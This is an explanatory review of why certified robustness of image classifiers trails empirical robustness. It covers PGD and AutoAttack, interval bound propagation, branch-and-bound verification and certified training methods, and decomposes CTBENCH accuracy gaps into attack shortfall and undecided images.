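# Why certified robustness lags empirical robustness

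## Attacks, proofs and the two ways to train for robustness

Adversarial robustness is a machine learning model's ability to keep giving the right answer when someone slightly alters its input to make it fail. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which are neural networks that take pixel values and return a score, called a logit, for each class. The class with the highest logit is the network's answer. An adversarial perturbation is a change to the image, within an agreed limit, that makes the network's answer wrong. Researchers measure empirical robustness by attacking the network and counting the images it still classifies correctly, and certified robustness by proving, image by image, that no permitted change alters the answer.

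Certified accuracy lags behind empirical accuracy, and *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) calls the gap "ever-present". *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025) reports results on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. At a small perturbation size, the highest accuracy under attack was 72.4 percent, while the highest certified accuracy was 64.4 percent.

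### The perturbation set and four accuracies

The agreed limit is usually a bound on the change to each pixel value. Given an image x and a radius ε, the permitted images are those in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than ε. This set is called the ℓ∞ ball around x. With pixel values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a radius of 8/255 lets each value move up or down by at most 8 of the 255 brightness steps. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 such values, so even counting only whole steps, the ball holds roughly 10^3780 images, far too many to check one at a time.

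Training needs a number to minimise, and the natural one is the worst-case loss. Let f be the network, y the right class and L a loss such as cross-entropy, which is large when the network gives the right class a low probability. The worst-case loss at x is

max L(f(x′), y) over all x′ in the ball around x.

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made the min-max formulation of robust training central to the field. In this formulation, training seeks the weights that minimise the average worst-case loss. The inner maximum, which is the worst-case loss on each input, is intractable for networks of useful size, so every practical method replaces it with a bound that can be computed. Adversarial training uses a lower bound, while the original form of certified training uses an upper bound.

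The same split runs through the accuracies. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly. True robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly everywhere in the ball, whether or not anyone can prove it. Attacked accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly after the attacks someone has tried, and certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and that a verifier, a program that searches for proofs, has proved robust. They come in a fixed order:

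certified ≤ true robust ≤ attacked ≤ clean.

An unaltered image lies in its own perturbation ball, so an image that the network already misclassifies counts as lost before any attack begins. A successful attack produces an actual image, and anyone can run the network on it to confirm the wrong answer. Attacks therefore never remove a truly robust image from the count, but they can miss a vulnerable image, so attacked accuracy is at or above the true robust accuracy. A correct proof never covers a vulnerable image, but a verifier can fail to find a proof that exists, so certified accuracy is at or below the true robust accuracy.

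This ordering holds for one network, one radius and one set of test images, but published tables sometimes report figures from different sets. De Palma lists a network for TinyImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, at 32.30 percent accuracy under attack and 32.6 percent certified accuracy. The certified figure can exceed the attacked one because it covers only the first 500 test images. Papers also differ in their terms. Mao and colleagues define "adversarial accuracy" as the share of truly robust images but measure it with attacks, so their published column is attacked accuracy in the sense used here.

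If no attack has broken a correctly classified image and no verifier has proved it robust, its robustness is undecided.

### Attacks and adversarial training

The basic attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts at a random point in the ball, computes how the loss changes with each pixel, moves every pixel by a small fixed step η in the direction that raises the loss, and clips the result back into the ball. Then it repeats:

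x′ ← Π[ x′ + η · sign(∇L(f(x′), y)) ]

where ∇L is the gradient with respect to the pixels and Π is the clipping. Mądry and colleagues had an empirical reason to trust this. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images and found final losses that clustered tightly, without outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, while granting that isolated higher peaks might exist.

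Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) give an example of such a peak in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*. A small network still classifies a handwritten eight correctly after 200 steps of PGD from each of ten random starts, but exhaustive search found an image in the same ball that the network classifies as a two.

PGD can also fail because of its step size or its loss function, as Croce and Hein (2020) showed in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. A fixed step size is often wrong. When a network is very confident, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss shrinks until the computer rounds it to zero, so the attack has no direction to follow. On one published CIFAR-10 defence, the gradient was zero for almost every pixel. Dividing all the logits by a constant made PGD work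 again without changing any of the network's decisions.

Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks without any tuning by the user. Two are versions of PGD that start with a large step and halve it when progress stalls. One uses cross-entropy, and the other uses a loss that divides the right class's lead by a difference between logits, so rescaling the logits has no effect. The other two attacks are FAB, which also uses gradients, and Square Attack, which only queries the network's outputs. On more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop exceeded ten percentage points. Croce and Hein proposed it as a minimal test for new defences, and it became the standard one. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes how the public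 leaderboard RobustBench ranks defences by it. Because AutoAttack is only a set of attacks, it gives an upper bound on robust accuracy.

For each batch of images, adversarial training uses PGD to attack the current network, replaces the images with the perturbed versions PGD finds, and updates the weights as usual. PGD returns only one point in the ball, so the loss there is a lower bound on the worst-case loss. When Croce and Hein surveyed the field, adversarial training was among the few defences that nobody had broken.

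### Proofs

To prove that an image is robust, a verifier must show that the smallest margin between the logit of the right class and any other logit is positive throughout the ball. Computing that margin exactly is NP-hard, and the running time of every known exact method can become impractically long as the network grows. A verifier is sound if everything it proves is true, and complete if it can prove everything that is true. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (Ferrari, Müller and colleagues, 2022) defines the terms this way. All the verifiers relevant here are sound. Incomplete ones compute a lower bound on the margin. A positive bound proves that the image is robust, but a negative bound is inconclusive.

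Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the incomplete verifier that needs the least computation. It encloses the ball in a box, with one interval per pixel, and pushes the box through the network layer by layer. A linear layer with weights W and bias b turns a box with centre μ and radius r into one with centre Wμ + b and radius |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The usual activation function, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), never decreases, so IBP applies it to both ends of each interval.

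Mao and colleagues illustrate this with the toy network y = 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂), where both inputs lie in [−1, 1]. The sum lies in [−2, 2], the ReLU turns this into [0, 2], and subtracting from 2 gives [0, 2], which is exactly the range of y.

The expression ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals |x|, so its true range on [−1, 1] is [0, 1]. IBP gives [0, 2] because it bounds each ReLU by [0, 1] and adds the bounds, without accounting for the fact that both terms depend on the same x. The sum could reach 2 only if x were 1 and −1 at once. Every ReLU network that computes |x| has some interval on which IBP's bounds are loose.

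Suppose a classifier built on this function gives the right class a constant logit of 1.5 and the wrong class a logit of |x|, and the test input is x = 0 with a radius of 1. The wrong class's logit never exceeds 1 within that radius, so the margin is at least 0.5 and the input is robust. IBP's upper bound on that logit is 2, so it guarantees only that the margin is at least −0.5 and cannot certify the input.

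*Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) sorts ReLU neurons by the lower and upper bounds, l and u, on their input. If l ≥ 0, the neuron passes its input through unchanged, and if u ≤ 0, it outputs zero. In both cases the neuron is stable, and the verifier can treat it as linear. If l < 0 < u, the neuron could switch between the two behaviors, so it is unstable. Both neurons in the |x| example are unstable, but so is the one in the first toy network, where IBP was exact. Instability made the bounds loose only where two unstable neurons shared an input and their outputs were later combined.

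Tighter incomplete verifiers track some of that sharing. They replace each unstable ReLU with a convex relaxation, which is a convex region that contains the ReLU's graph. The upper edge of the region is the straight line u(z − l)/(u − l). In the example, this gives ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. Adding these bounds cancels x and leaves an upper bound of 1, which is exact and proves the input robust. Relaxations that handle neurons one at a time lose precision on larger networks, so Ferrari and colleagues add constraints that relate several neurons to each other.

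Complete verifiers use branch and bound to settle the cases that a single bound leaves undecided. The verifier picks an unstable neuron and splits the problem into two halves, one where the neuron's input is non-negative and one where it is negative, so that the neuron is linear in each. It computes a new bound for each half, sets aside any half where the bound proves a positive margin, and splits the others again. It also tries concrete inputs, and a single misclassified one disproves robustness. In the |x| example, one split is enough even for plain IBP. With x in [0, 1], the second ReLU outputs zero and the sum is at most 1, and the other half is symmetric. The method is complete because the network is linear on each piece once every unstable neuron has a fixed state.

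Earlier fast bounding methods could work out that x + y lies in [−2, 2] when x and y each lie in [−1, 1], but they could not use a condition such as x − y ≥ 0 that came from a split elsewhere in the network. Wang and colleagues built such conditions into the bounds, and their method ran up to three orders of magnitude faster than branch and bound with linear programming. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) still describes case splitting with bound propagation as the design of most modern verifiers.

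Splitting can be slow because k unstable neurons can produce as many as 2^k pieces. *Linearity Grafting* (2022) adds that a large k also loosens the bound on each piece, sometimes so much that no image gets a certificate. In practice researchers set a time limit, such as the 1,000 seconds per image used by Mao and colleagues or the 600 used by De Palma. A verifier that is complete in theory therefore leaves some images undecided, and certified accuracy depends on the verifier and its time limit as well as the network.

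### Training on bounds

Verifiers seldom finish in reasonable time on adversarially trained networks. Certified training changes the network instead, by putting the bounds into the loss. In the version of Gowal and colleagues, IBP supplies a lower and an upper bound for every logit. The procedure then assembles the least favourable combination, ẑ: the lower bound for the right class and the upper bound for every other class. The loss is ordinary cross-entropy at that point,

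L_IBP = L(ẑ, y) ≥ worst-case loss.

For the |x| classifier, the true worst-case loss is ln(1 + e^−0.5), about 0.47, and the IBP loss is ln(1 + e^0.5), about 0.97. Adversarial training would use a loss of 0.47 if PGD reached either end of the interval. If PGD started exactly at x = 0, where the gradient is zero by the usual convention, it would stay there and the loss would be 0.20.

Bounding each logit separately makes the bounds on their differences too loose when logits share terms. If z₁ = h and z₂ = h − 1 with h in [0, 5], separate bounds allow z₂ to exceed z₁ by 4, even though z₂ is always 1 less than z₁. Gowal and colleagues therefore combine the last linear layer with the comparison and bound the difference directly. Because training is otherwise unstable, they also start with a radius of zero and only the clean loss, then slowly raise the radius and shift weight onto the IBP loss.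 The bounds take about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network.

Networks trained this way are easy to verify but pay for it in clean accuracy. Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, blame the size of the boxes: most linear and convolutional layers in their measurements enlarged a box between 10 and 100 times, so the loss punishes the network for outputs it could never produce. Their method, SABR, propagates a smaller box. It runs PGD to find an attack point x_adv, sets a box radius τ = λε with λ between 0 and 1, and moves the centre just far enough towards x for the box to fit inside the original ball:

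L_SABR = L_IBP computed on the box of radius τ around Π(x_adv),

where Π here projects onto the ball of radius ε − τ around x. In the |x| example, with the attack point at 1 and λ = 1/4, the small box is [0.5, 1]. Both neurons are stable there and the loss is 0.47, the true worst case. With λ = 3/4 the box is [−0.5, 1] and the loss rises to 0.69. With λ = 1 it is the full IBP loss again. MTL-IBP, from De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, gets a similar range by plain averaging:

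L_MTL = (1 − α) · L(f(x_adv), y) + α · L_IBP,

which with α = 1/2 gives 0.72 in the example.

In general, neither loss is guaranteed to bound the worst case, but this does not weaken the final certificate, because a verifier checks the full ball after training. The parameters λ and α control how easy that check is and how much clean accuracy the network loses in exchange. De Palma and colleagues advise larger values of α when the verifier is less precise. In their experiments, losses closer to the true worst case did not necessarily give better trade-offs between accuracy and robustness.

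## Splitting the gap into failed proofs and real vulnerability

What the gap between attacked and certified accuracy means depends on whether both figures describe the same network. If they do, the gap consists entirely of undecided images. On CIFAR-10, however, the eight-point gap is between an adversarially trained network (72.4 percent) and one produced by certified training (64.4 percent). Part of that gap may be undecided images, and the rest is a difference in how often the two networks fail under attack.

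The difference between the two networks, here called the training gap, splits exactly. Let A_adv be the attacked accuracy of the adversarially trained network, A_cert the attacked accuracy of the certified network, and C_cert the certified accuracy of the certified network. Adding and subtracting A_cert gives

A_adv − C_cert = (A_adv − A_cert) + (A_cert − C_cert).

A_adv − A_cert is the certified network's shortfall under attack, and A_cert − C_cert is its undecided share.

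A better verifier can shrink the undecided share, but it can't certify an image that has a known counterexample, so a network's attacked accuracy is an upper limit on its certified accuracy. For example, Müller and colleagues re-verified older certified networks with MN-BaB, the complete verifier of Ferrari and colleagues. One network had been trained with CROWN-IBP, which tightens the interval bounds with linear relaxations. Its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 rose from 54.0 to 58.2 percent. Because its attacked accuracy was 59.6 percent, even a perfect verifier could have certified no more than that, which is three points below the 62.6 percent already certified with SABR, Müller and colleagues' own method.

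### The benchmark

CTBENCH is the best source for this arithmetic, because Mao and colleagues trained every method on the same network, CNN7, and tuned each one separately. CNN7 has seven convolutional and linear layers and more than 10 million parameters. Differences in setup can change the gap by several points. Earlier work reported 52.85 percent certified accuracy for IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, while the CTBENCH version reached 55.99 percent. Part of the gain comes from a stronger verifier, as Müller and colleagues note that earlier researchers had checked IBP networks with interval bounds alone. The rest comes from corrected code and better tuning, whose effects Mao and colleagues say they cannot fully separate.

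Two of the eight methods, PGD training and EDAC, are adversarial. EDAC, from *Generating Less Certain Adversarial Examples Improves Robust Generalization* (2023), trains on adversarial examples that the network classifies with less confidence. Among the certified methods, TAPS uses intervals for the first part of the network and PGD for the rest, and STAPS does the same but starts from SABR's small box. MNIST, the easiest dataset, consists of handwritten digits. Its radius of 0.3 is nearly a third of the full brightness range.

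Each cell below gives clean, attacked and certified accuracy, in percent.

| Training | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 | MNIST, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 88.67 / 72.41 / ≈0 | 78.71 / 35.93 / ≈0 | 46.78 / 33.16 / ≈0 | 99.43 / 93.83 / ≈0 |
| EDAC | 89.18 / 72.42 / ≈0 | 78.95 / 42.48 / ≈0 | 46.79 / 33.16 / ≈0 | 99.51 / 95.02 / ≈0 |
| IBP | 67.49 / 56.10 / 55.99 | 48.51 / 35.48 / 35.28 | 26.77 / 19.84 / 19.82 | 98.54 / 94.30 / 93.80 |
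| CROWN-IBP | 67.60 / 57.28 / 57.11 | 48.25 / 32.77 / 32.59 | 28.44 / 22.31 / 22.14 | 98.48 / 94.29 / 93.90 |
| SABR | 77.86 / 65.56 / 63.61 | 52.71 / 36.11 / 35.34 | 30.58 / 21.16 / 20.96 | 98.66 / 94.46 / 93.68 |
| TAPS | 74.44 / 62.62 / 61.27 | 49.96 / 35.69 / 35.25 | 28.64 / 21.71 / 21.58 | 98.56 / 94.66 / 93.95 |
| STAPS | 77.05 / 66.09 / 64.21 | 51.49 / 35.54 / 35.11 | 30.63 / 22.57 / 22.31 | 98.74 / 94.36 / 93.64 |
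| MTL-IBP | 78.82 / 67.69 / 64.41 | 54.28 / 36.02 / 35.41 | 35.97 / 28.49 / 27.73 | 98.74 / 94.55 / 93.90 |

The "≈0" entries are estimates because Mao and colleagues ran the verifier on only the first ten images for the PGD and EDAC networks, and it proved none of them robust.

The adversarially trained networks were tested with AutoAttack, and the certified ones with PGD plus MN-BaB's own search for counterexamples. Mao and colleagues judge the two attacks to be about equally strong, with the second slightly stronger on certified networks. Any such advantage moves a few images from undecided to broken but doesn't change the training gap, since A_cert cancels out of the total.

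### The sum at 2/255

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, PGD and EDAC have equal accuracy under attack, so either can serve as the baseline. Measured against PGD's 72.41 percent, MTL-IBP has a training gap of 72.41 − 64.41 = 8.00 points. Of these, 72.41 − 67.69 = 4.72 are lower accuracy under attack, and 67.69 − 64.41 = 3.28 are undecided, meaning neither broken by the attack nor certified. Pure IBP has a gap of 16.42 points, of which 16.31 are lower accuracy under attack and 0.11 are undecided.

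| Training | Gap to PGD | Shortfall under attack | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 16.42 | 16.31 | 0.11 |
| CROWN-IBP | 15.30 | 15.13 | 0.17 |
| TAPS | 11.14 | 9.79 | 1.35 |
| SABR | 8.80 | 6.85 | 1.95 |
| STAPS | 8.20 | 6.32 | 1.88 |
| MTL-IBP | 8.00 | 4.72 | 3.28 |

The test set has 10,000 images, so a perfect verifier could add at most 0.11 points, or eleven images, to pure IBP's score. On every other uncertified image, the IBP network gives a reproducible wrong answer, either on the image itself or on a permitted alteration of it. Failed proofs therefore account for very little of what is wrong with IBP training.

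Mixed losses make the network more robust, but they also lead to more failed proofs. Going from IBP to MTL-IBP cuts the shortfall under attack by 11.59 points and adds 3.17 points of undecided images, for a net gain of 8.42 points in certified accuracy. This gain depends on using a complete verifier. Mao and colleagues certified only 0.62 percent of the images for the MTL-IBP network with plain interval bounds, 23.31 percent with CROWN-IBP's bounds, and 64.41 percent with MN-BaB, which is complete. For the pure IBP network, the same three verifiers certified 54.22, 54.57 and 55.99 percent.

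How much of the gap is undecided also depends on the hyperparameters, which researchers choose to maximise certified accuracy. MTL-IBP's α, the weight on the interval loss, is 0.01 in the 2/255 row. Mao and colleagues found that relaxing the interval constraint raises both clean and certified accuracy at first, but that relaxing it further makes certified accuracy drop sharply while clean accuracy keeps rising. Certified accuracy is attacked accuracy minus the undecided share, so at its peak, a slight further relaxation must raise attacked accuracy and the undecided share equally. A published row from near that peak will normally contain some undecided images, which are not by themselves evidence of a weak verifier.

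Later results at 2/255 show that two methods can split a similar gap very differently. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, kept MTL-IBP's interval term and changed the adversarial one. Their student network learns to give attacked images the same class probabilities that an adversarially trained teacher gives the unaltered images. The teacher at 2/255 was CTBENCH's own PGD network, so the gap is again measured from that network's 72.41 percent accuracy under attack. The student scored 68.39 percent under attack and 65.08 percent certified. Its gap of 7.33 points therefore consists of a 4.02-point shortfall in accuracy under attack and 3.31 points of undecided images, which withstood the attack but were not certified. The whole gain in certified accuracy over MTL-IBP came from higher accuracy under attack.

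De Palma's method, CC-Dist, also learns from an adversarially trained teacher, but it matches the teacher's internal features instead of its output probabilities. Over six runs, CC-Dist averaged 70.62 percent accuracy under AutoAttack and 64.43 percent certified accuracy. One of the PGD teachers scored 73.26 percent under the same attack, so the gap between that score and CC-Dist's certified accuracy is about 8.83 points, of which 2.64 are shortfall and 6.19 are undecided. CC-Dist's certified accuracy is almost the same as the figure CTBENCH reports for MTL-IBP, but undecided images make up about 70 percent of CC-Dist's gap, compared with 41 percent of MTL-IBP's.

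When Melis and colleagues retrained CC-Dist in the CTBENCH library with their own teacher, it reached 69.97 percent accuracy under attack but only 59.80 percent certified accuracy, which leaves more than ten points undecided. They acknowledge that more tuning might have improved its results. Still, most of the gap for CC-Dist at this radius comes from failed proofs, so the conclusion about pure IBP does not apply to every certified network.

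### Clean errors and broken images

Attacked accuracy is clean accuracy minus the share of broken images, meaning those that the network classifies correctly until an attack alters them. The shortfall under attack therefore splits once more:

shortfall = (clean accuracy the certified network gives up) − (broken images it avoids).

Every test image then falls into exactly one of four groups, so each row below adds up to 100 percent, except for the adversarially trained networks, where the numbers are approximate.

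| Radius | Training | Misclassified unaltered | Broken by attack | Undecided | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | PGD | 11.33 | 16.26 | 72.41 | ≈0 |
| 2/255 | IBP | 32.51 | 11.39 | 0.11 | 55.99 |
| 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 21.18 | 11.13 | 3.28 | 64.41 |
| 8/255 | PGD | 21.29 | 42.78 | 35.93 | ≈0 |
| 8/255 | EDAC | 21.05 | 36.47 | 42.48 | ≈0 |
| 8/255 | IBP | 51.49 | 13.03 | 0.20 | 35.28 |
| 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 45.72 | 18.26 | 0.61 | 35.41 |

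Certified networks fall behind because they misclassify more clean images. At 8/255, attacks lower the PGD network's accuracy by 42.78 points and the IBP network's by only 13.03, a difference of 29.75 points. But the IBP network misclassifies more than half of the unaltered images, compared with about a fifth for the PGD network. Its clean accuracy is 30.20 points lower, so its accuracy under attack ends up 0.45 points below the PGD network's.

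An attack cannot break an image that the network already misclassifies, so a less accurate network has fewer correct answers to lose. Dividing by the number of correct answers corrects for this. At 8/255, attacks overturn 54 percent of the PGD network's correct answers, 46 percent of EDAC's, 34 percent of MTL-IBP's and 27 percent of IBP's. The certified networks keep a larger share of their correct answers, but that may be because the images they classify correctly are easier. Shares of a test set are not enough to tell whether this is the reason.

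At 2/255 the trade between clean accuracy and broken images is less even. MTL-IBP loses 9.85 points of clean accuracy and avoids 5.13 points of broken images, which leaves its 4.72-point shortfall. IBP loses 21.18 points and avoids only 4.87. The result is similar on TinyImageNet at 1/255, where MTL-IBP loses 10.81 points and avoids 6.14. Another 0.76 points are undecided, which brings its gap to PGD to 5.43 points. Pure IBP's gap there is 13.34 points, of which 0.02 are undecided.

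Like CTBENCH, *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations* (2023) found that certified training reduces real accuracy. It compared the two kinds of training directly on three image datasets. In most tasks, certified training had higher clean error and higher robust error, both for per-pixel limits on the perturbation and for limits on its Euclidean length. The paper criticizes the best-known work on certified training for omitting this comparison.

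Mao and colleagues counted how many of their six certified networks for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 certified each test image. They found 2,350 images that none of the networks certified, compared with the 35 expected if the networks had failed independently. The pure IBP network has only eleven undecided images, so it demonstrably fails on at least 2,339 of the 2,350. At 8/255, they found 5,206 images that no network certified, compared with 766 expected. Mao and colleagues suggest that each input may have an intrinsic difficulty.

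Each of the other 7,650 images was certified at 2/255 by at least one of the six networks. That is 76.5 percent of the test set, more than the PGD network classifies correctly under attack. Many of the images that a given certified network fails to certify can therefore be certified by another network with the same architecture. This does not give a classifier with 76.5 percent certified accuracy, because choosing the right network for each image would require knowing the answer beforehand.

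### The choice of baseline

At 8/255, the training gap is only 0.52 points with PGD as the baseline, since the PGD network scores 35.93 percent under attack and MTL-IBP certifies 35.41 percent. The gap consists of a shortfall of −0.09 points, meaning the certified network does very slightly better under attack, and 0.61 points undecided. With EDAC as the baseline, the gap is 42.48 − 35.41 = 7.07 points, of which 6.46 are shortfall and 0.61 undecided. For pure IBP, the EDAC gap is 7.20 points, of which 7.00 are shortfall and 0.20 undecided.

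EDAC is the fairer comparison, because there is good evidence that the PGD figure is unrepresentative of PGD training. Melis and colleagues compared two schedules for PGD training of the same architecture at 8/255. CTBENCH's schedule runs for 240 epochs (passes through the training data) with the Adam optimiser, and its network scores 35.93 percent under AutoAttack. A 30-epoch schedule, using plain gradient descent with momentum and a learning rate that rises and then falls, gave 42.55 percent. The shorter schedule lowered clean accuracy by 2.57 points and raised accuracy under attack by 6.62. De Palma's PGD-trained teacher, which used a similar short schedule, scored 41.62 percent. A likely cause is robust overfitting, in which attacked test accuracy declines late in adversarial training. *Generating Less Certain Adversarial Examples Improves Robust Generalization* reports that its approach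 reduces this overfitting.

At the larger radius, a well-trained CNN7 reaches about 42 percent accuracy under attack, and the certified networks are some seven points behind it. A reader who saw only the PGD row might miss this difference and conclude that certified training had caught up. Lower accuracy under attack accounts for roughly nine tenths of MTL-IBP's gap. The undecided share is small, which fits how Mao and colleagues tuned the method. They set MTL-IBP's weight on the interval loss to 0.5 at 8/255, fifty times its value at 2/255, which makes the network much easier to verify.

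On MNIST at 0.3, the sign of the gap depends on the baseline. TAPS certifies 93.95 percent, more than the PGD network's 93.83 percent accuracy under attack. But TAPS is 1.07 points behind EDAC's 95.02 percent, with 0.36 points of shortfall and 0.71 undecided. Undecided images make up most of this gap, though the gap is too small to support much of a conclusion.

All of these baselines are CNN7 networks. Larger adversarially trained networks score higher under attack, but a gap measured against them would reflect network size as well as training method.

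Random variation also limits the precision of these sums, so the second decimal is useful mainly for making the parts add up. The main CTBENCH figures come from a single random seed per method. Over three seeds at 2/255, MTL-IBP averaged 64.00 percent certified accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.37, and using that average would widen the gap from 8.00 points to 8.41. At 8/255, IBP averaged 34.99, SABR 34.97 and MTL-IBP 35.23, with standard deviations between 0.18 and 0.62, so the three are too close to rank on certified accuracy. Mao and colleagues don't report this variation for the PGD and EDAC networks.

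### What attacks and verifiers leave open

At 2/255, the MTL-IBP network's true robust accuracy lies in a narrow range, between 64.41 and 67.69 percent, while the PGD network's could be anywhere from almost zero to 72.41 percent. The training gap subtracts one network's lower bound from the other's upper bound, so looseness in either bound widens it.

The PGD network's true robust accuracy can therefore exceed the MTL-IBP network's by at most 8.00 points, and the real difference could be smaller. If stronger attacks broke another five percent of the test images on the PGD network and none on the MTL-IBP network, the MTL-IBP network's 4.72-point shortfall would disappear, although all its known failures would remain.

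It is hard to judge whether that is likely. Attacks missed at most eleven vulnerable images in 10,000 on the pure IBP network, but they may miss more on the PGD network. Certified networks have fewer neurons that change state within the ball, which makes the worst point easier for a gradient attack to find. However, adversarial training has survived years of attempts to break it, so the PGD network's score is probably not off by much. Nobody has proved this, and current verifiers cannot do so.

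The undecided images of a certified network could be robust or vulnerable. Mao and colleagues ran a second complete verifier, OVAL, alongside MN-BaB on CIFAR-10. The two reached different results on only 15 of the 10,000 images at 2/255 and on 9 at 8/255. Pooling their proofs at 2/255 would certify 64.51 percent of the images, barely more than either verifier alone. But both verifiers rest on the same principles, as Mao and colleagues point out, so they may well fail on the same robust images. Their agreement is therefore only weak evidence that the images still undecided are mostly vulnerable.

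## What stronger verifiers can and cannot recover

An optimistic explanation of the gap is that adversarially trained networks are already robust, but current verifiers can't prove it. If so, a better verifier could close the gap, and certified training would be sacrificing accuracy unnecessarily. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, proving robustness for every image that the attacks failed to break would put CTBENCH's PGD network eight points ahead of MTL-IBP.

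Stronger verifiers can certify the undecided images only if those images are robust, their robustness has proofs of practical length, and the verifiers can find those proofs. Exact results on small networks give some evidence that the images are robust. The main obstacles are the length of the proofs and the difficulty of finding them.

### Ten minutes per image

De Palma ran branch and bound for up to 600 seconds per image on adversarially trained CNN7 networks, the teachers in his distillation method. This takes so much computation that he covered only the first 500 test images of each dataset. The table also gives the student networks' certified accuracy on the same 500 images. ImageNet64 consists of ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. All figures are percentages.

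| Dataset and radius | Teacher, attacked (full test set) | Teacher, certified (first 500) | Student, certified (first 500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 73.26 | 1.2 | 64.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 41.62 | 0.0 | 35.8 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 34.17 | 17.4 | 32.6 |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 25.34 | 0.0 | 5.6 |

At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, ten minutes per image produced six proofs in 500 attempts. At 8/255 it produced none.

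The attacked and certified columns cover different images, so subtracting one from the other would be misleading. On ImageNet64, the student certified only 5.6 percent of the images in its certified column, while the same training method averaged 14.12 percent in De Palma's main results. The teacher's and student's certified columns cover the same images, so comparing those two is sound.

TinyImageNet is the exception, where the teacher had 87 certificates, more than half of the student's 163, so adversarial training does not always make proofs impossible. The small radius probably helps, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the ImageNet64 teacher had no certificates at the same radius.

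### Why the proofs are hard to find

*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang et al., 2019) credits Katz et al. and Weng et al. with showing that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Strictly, the NP-complete problem is deciding whether a counterexample exists. Checking a proposed counterexample is quick, but known methods can take exponentially long to find one or rule one out.

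A set of test problems from VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, shows where the difficulty comes from. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe networks that encode logical formulas. Each input stands for a variable, with 0 for false and 1 for true, and a formula is a list of clauses that must all hold, such as "a or b or not c". The expression

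ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c))

equals 1 if this clause fails and 0 if it holds, so one layer of ReLUs can count the failed clauses. A few more neurons rule out inputs strictly between 0 and 1. Proving that the count never reaches zero then amounts to proving that the formula has no solution, which is a famously hard problem.

Hardness also limits how short a proof of robustness can be. A single misclassified image in the ball proves that a network is vulnerable, but a proof of robustness must cover every image in the ball. Unless the complexity classes NP and co-NP are equal, which most complexity theorists doubt, no proof system has short proofs for all robust inputs. A robust image could therefore have no proof short enough for a computer to write out.

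These results concern the worst case, which a trained image classifier need not resemble. Four tools in the 2026 competition solved even the logical formulas, all 100 of them, with up to 100 variables each.

In practice the difficulty comes from unstable neurons. Since k of them can create 2^k cases, a verifier that becomes a thousand times faster can afford only about ten more levels of complete splitting. Tighter bounds help more, because they let the verifier discard whole groups of cases early. Unfortunately, loose bounds in one layer make the bounds in the next layer looser still. Take

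h = ReLU(x + y) + ReLU(x − y), with x and y in [−1, 1].

The maximum of h is 2. Each ReLU has an input z in [−2, 2], so the straight-line upper bound from the usual convex relaxation is (z + 2)/2. Adding the two bounds gives h ≤ x + 2, which allows h to reach 3.

Suppose the next layer computes ReLU(h − 2). This neuron always outputs zero, but the verifier's upper bound on its input is 1, so the verifier treats it as unstable. The verifier may have to split a neuron that never changes state, and if it relaxes the neuron instead, it passes the extra slack on to later layers. This can happen many times in a deep network.

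The speed of exact verification depends on how the network was trained. Salman and colleagues report that it was fast on networks trained with a linear relaxation in the loss and much slower on normally trained ones.

### The convex relaxation barrier

By 2019 there were many fast verifiers based on convex relaxations, but it was unclear how much a better one could improve on them. Salman and colleagues put these methods into a common framework, in which a verifier relaxes each activation function separately. For ReLU, the tightest such relaxation is the triangle between the function and its straight-line upper bound. They also proved that solving the dual problem leads to the same best possible bound, so faster or cleverer algorithms of this type could approach that bound but not improve on it.

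They then computed the best bound exactly for deep ReLU networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, some normally and some for robustness. They had to solve optimisation problems for the individual neurons as well as for the output, because each layer's relaxation depends on bounds for its inputs. The experiments took more than 22 CPU-years.

The exact solution was only slightly better than a fast existing method by Wong and Kolter. PGD gives an upper bound on the largest radius at which no adversarial example exists, and this bound was consistently 1.5 to 5 times the certified lower bound. For a network certified up to 2/255, the attack would first succeed somewhere between 3/255 and 10/255.

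A weak attack could also produce a gap like this. But Salman and colleagues also compared the relaxation with exact answers from mixed integer programming, which gives each unstable ReLU a variable for its state. Solving the relaxation perfectly closed little of the gap to those answers, so much of the looseness came from the relaxation itself.

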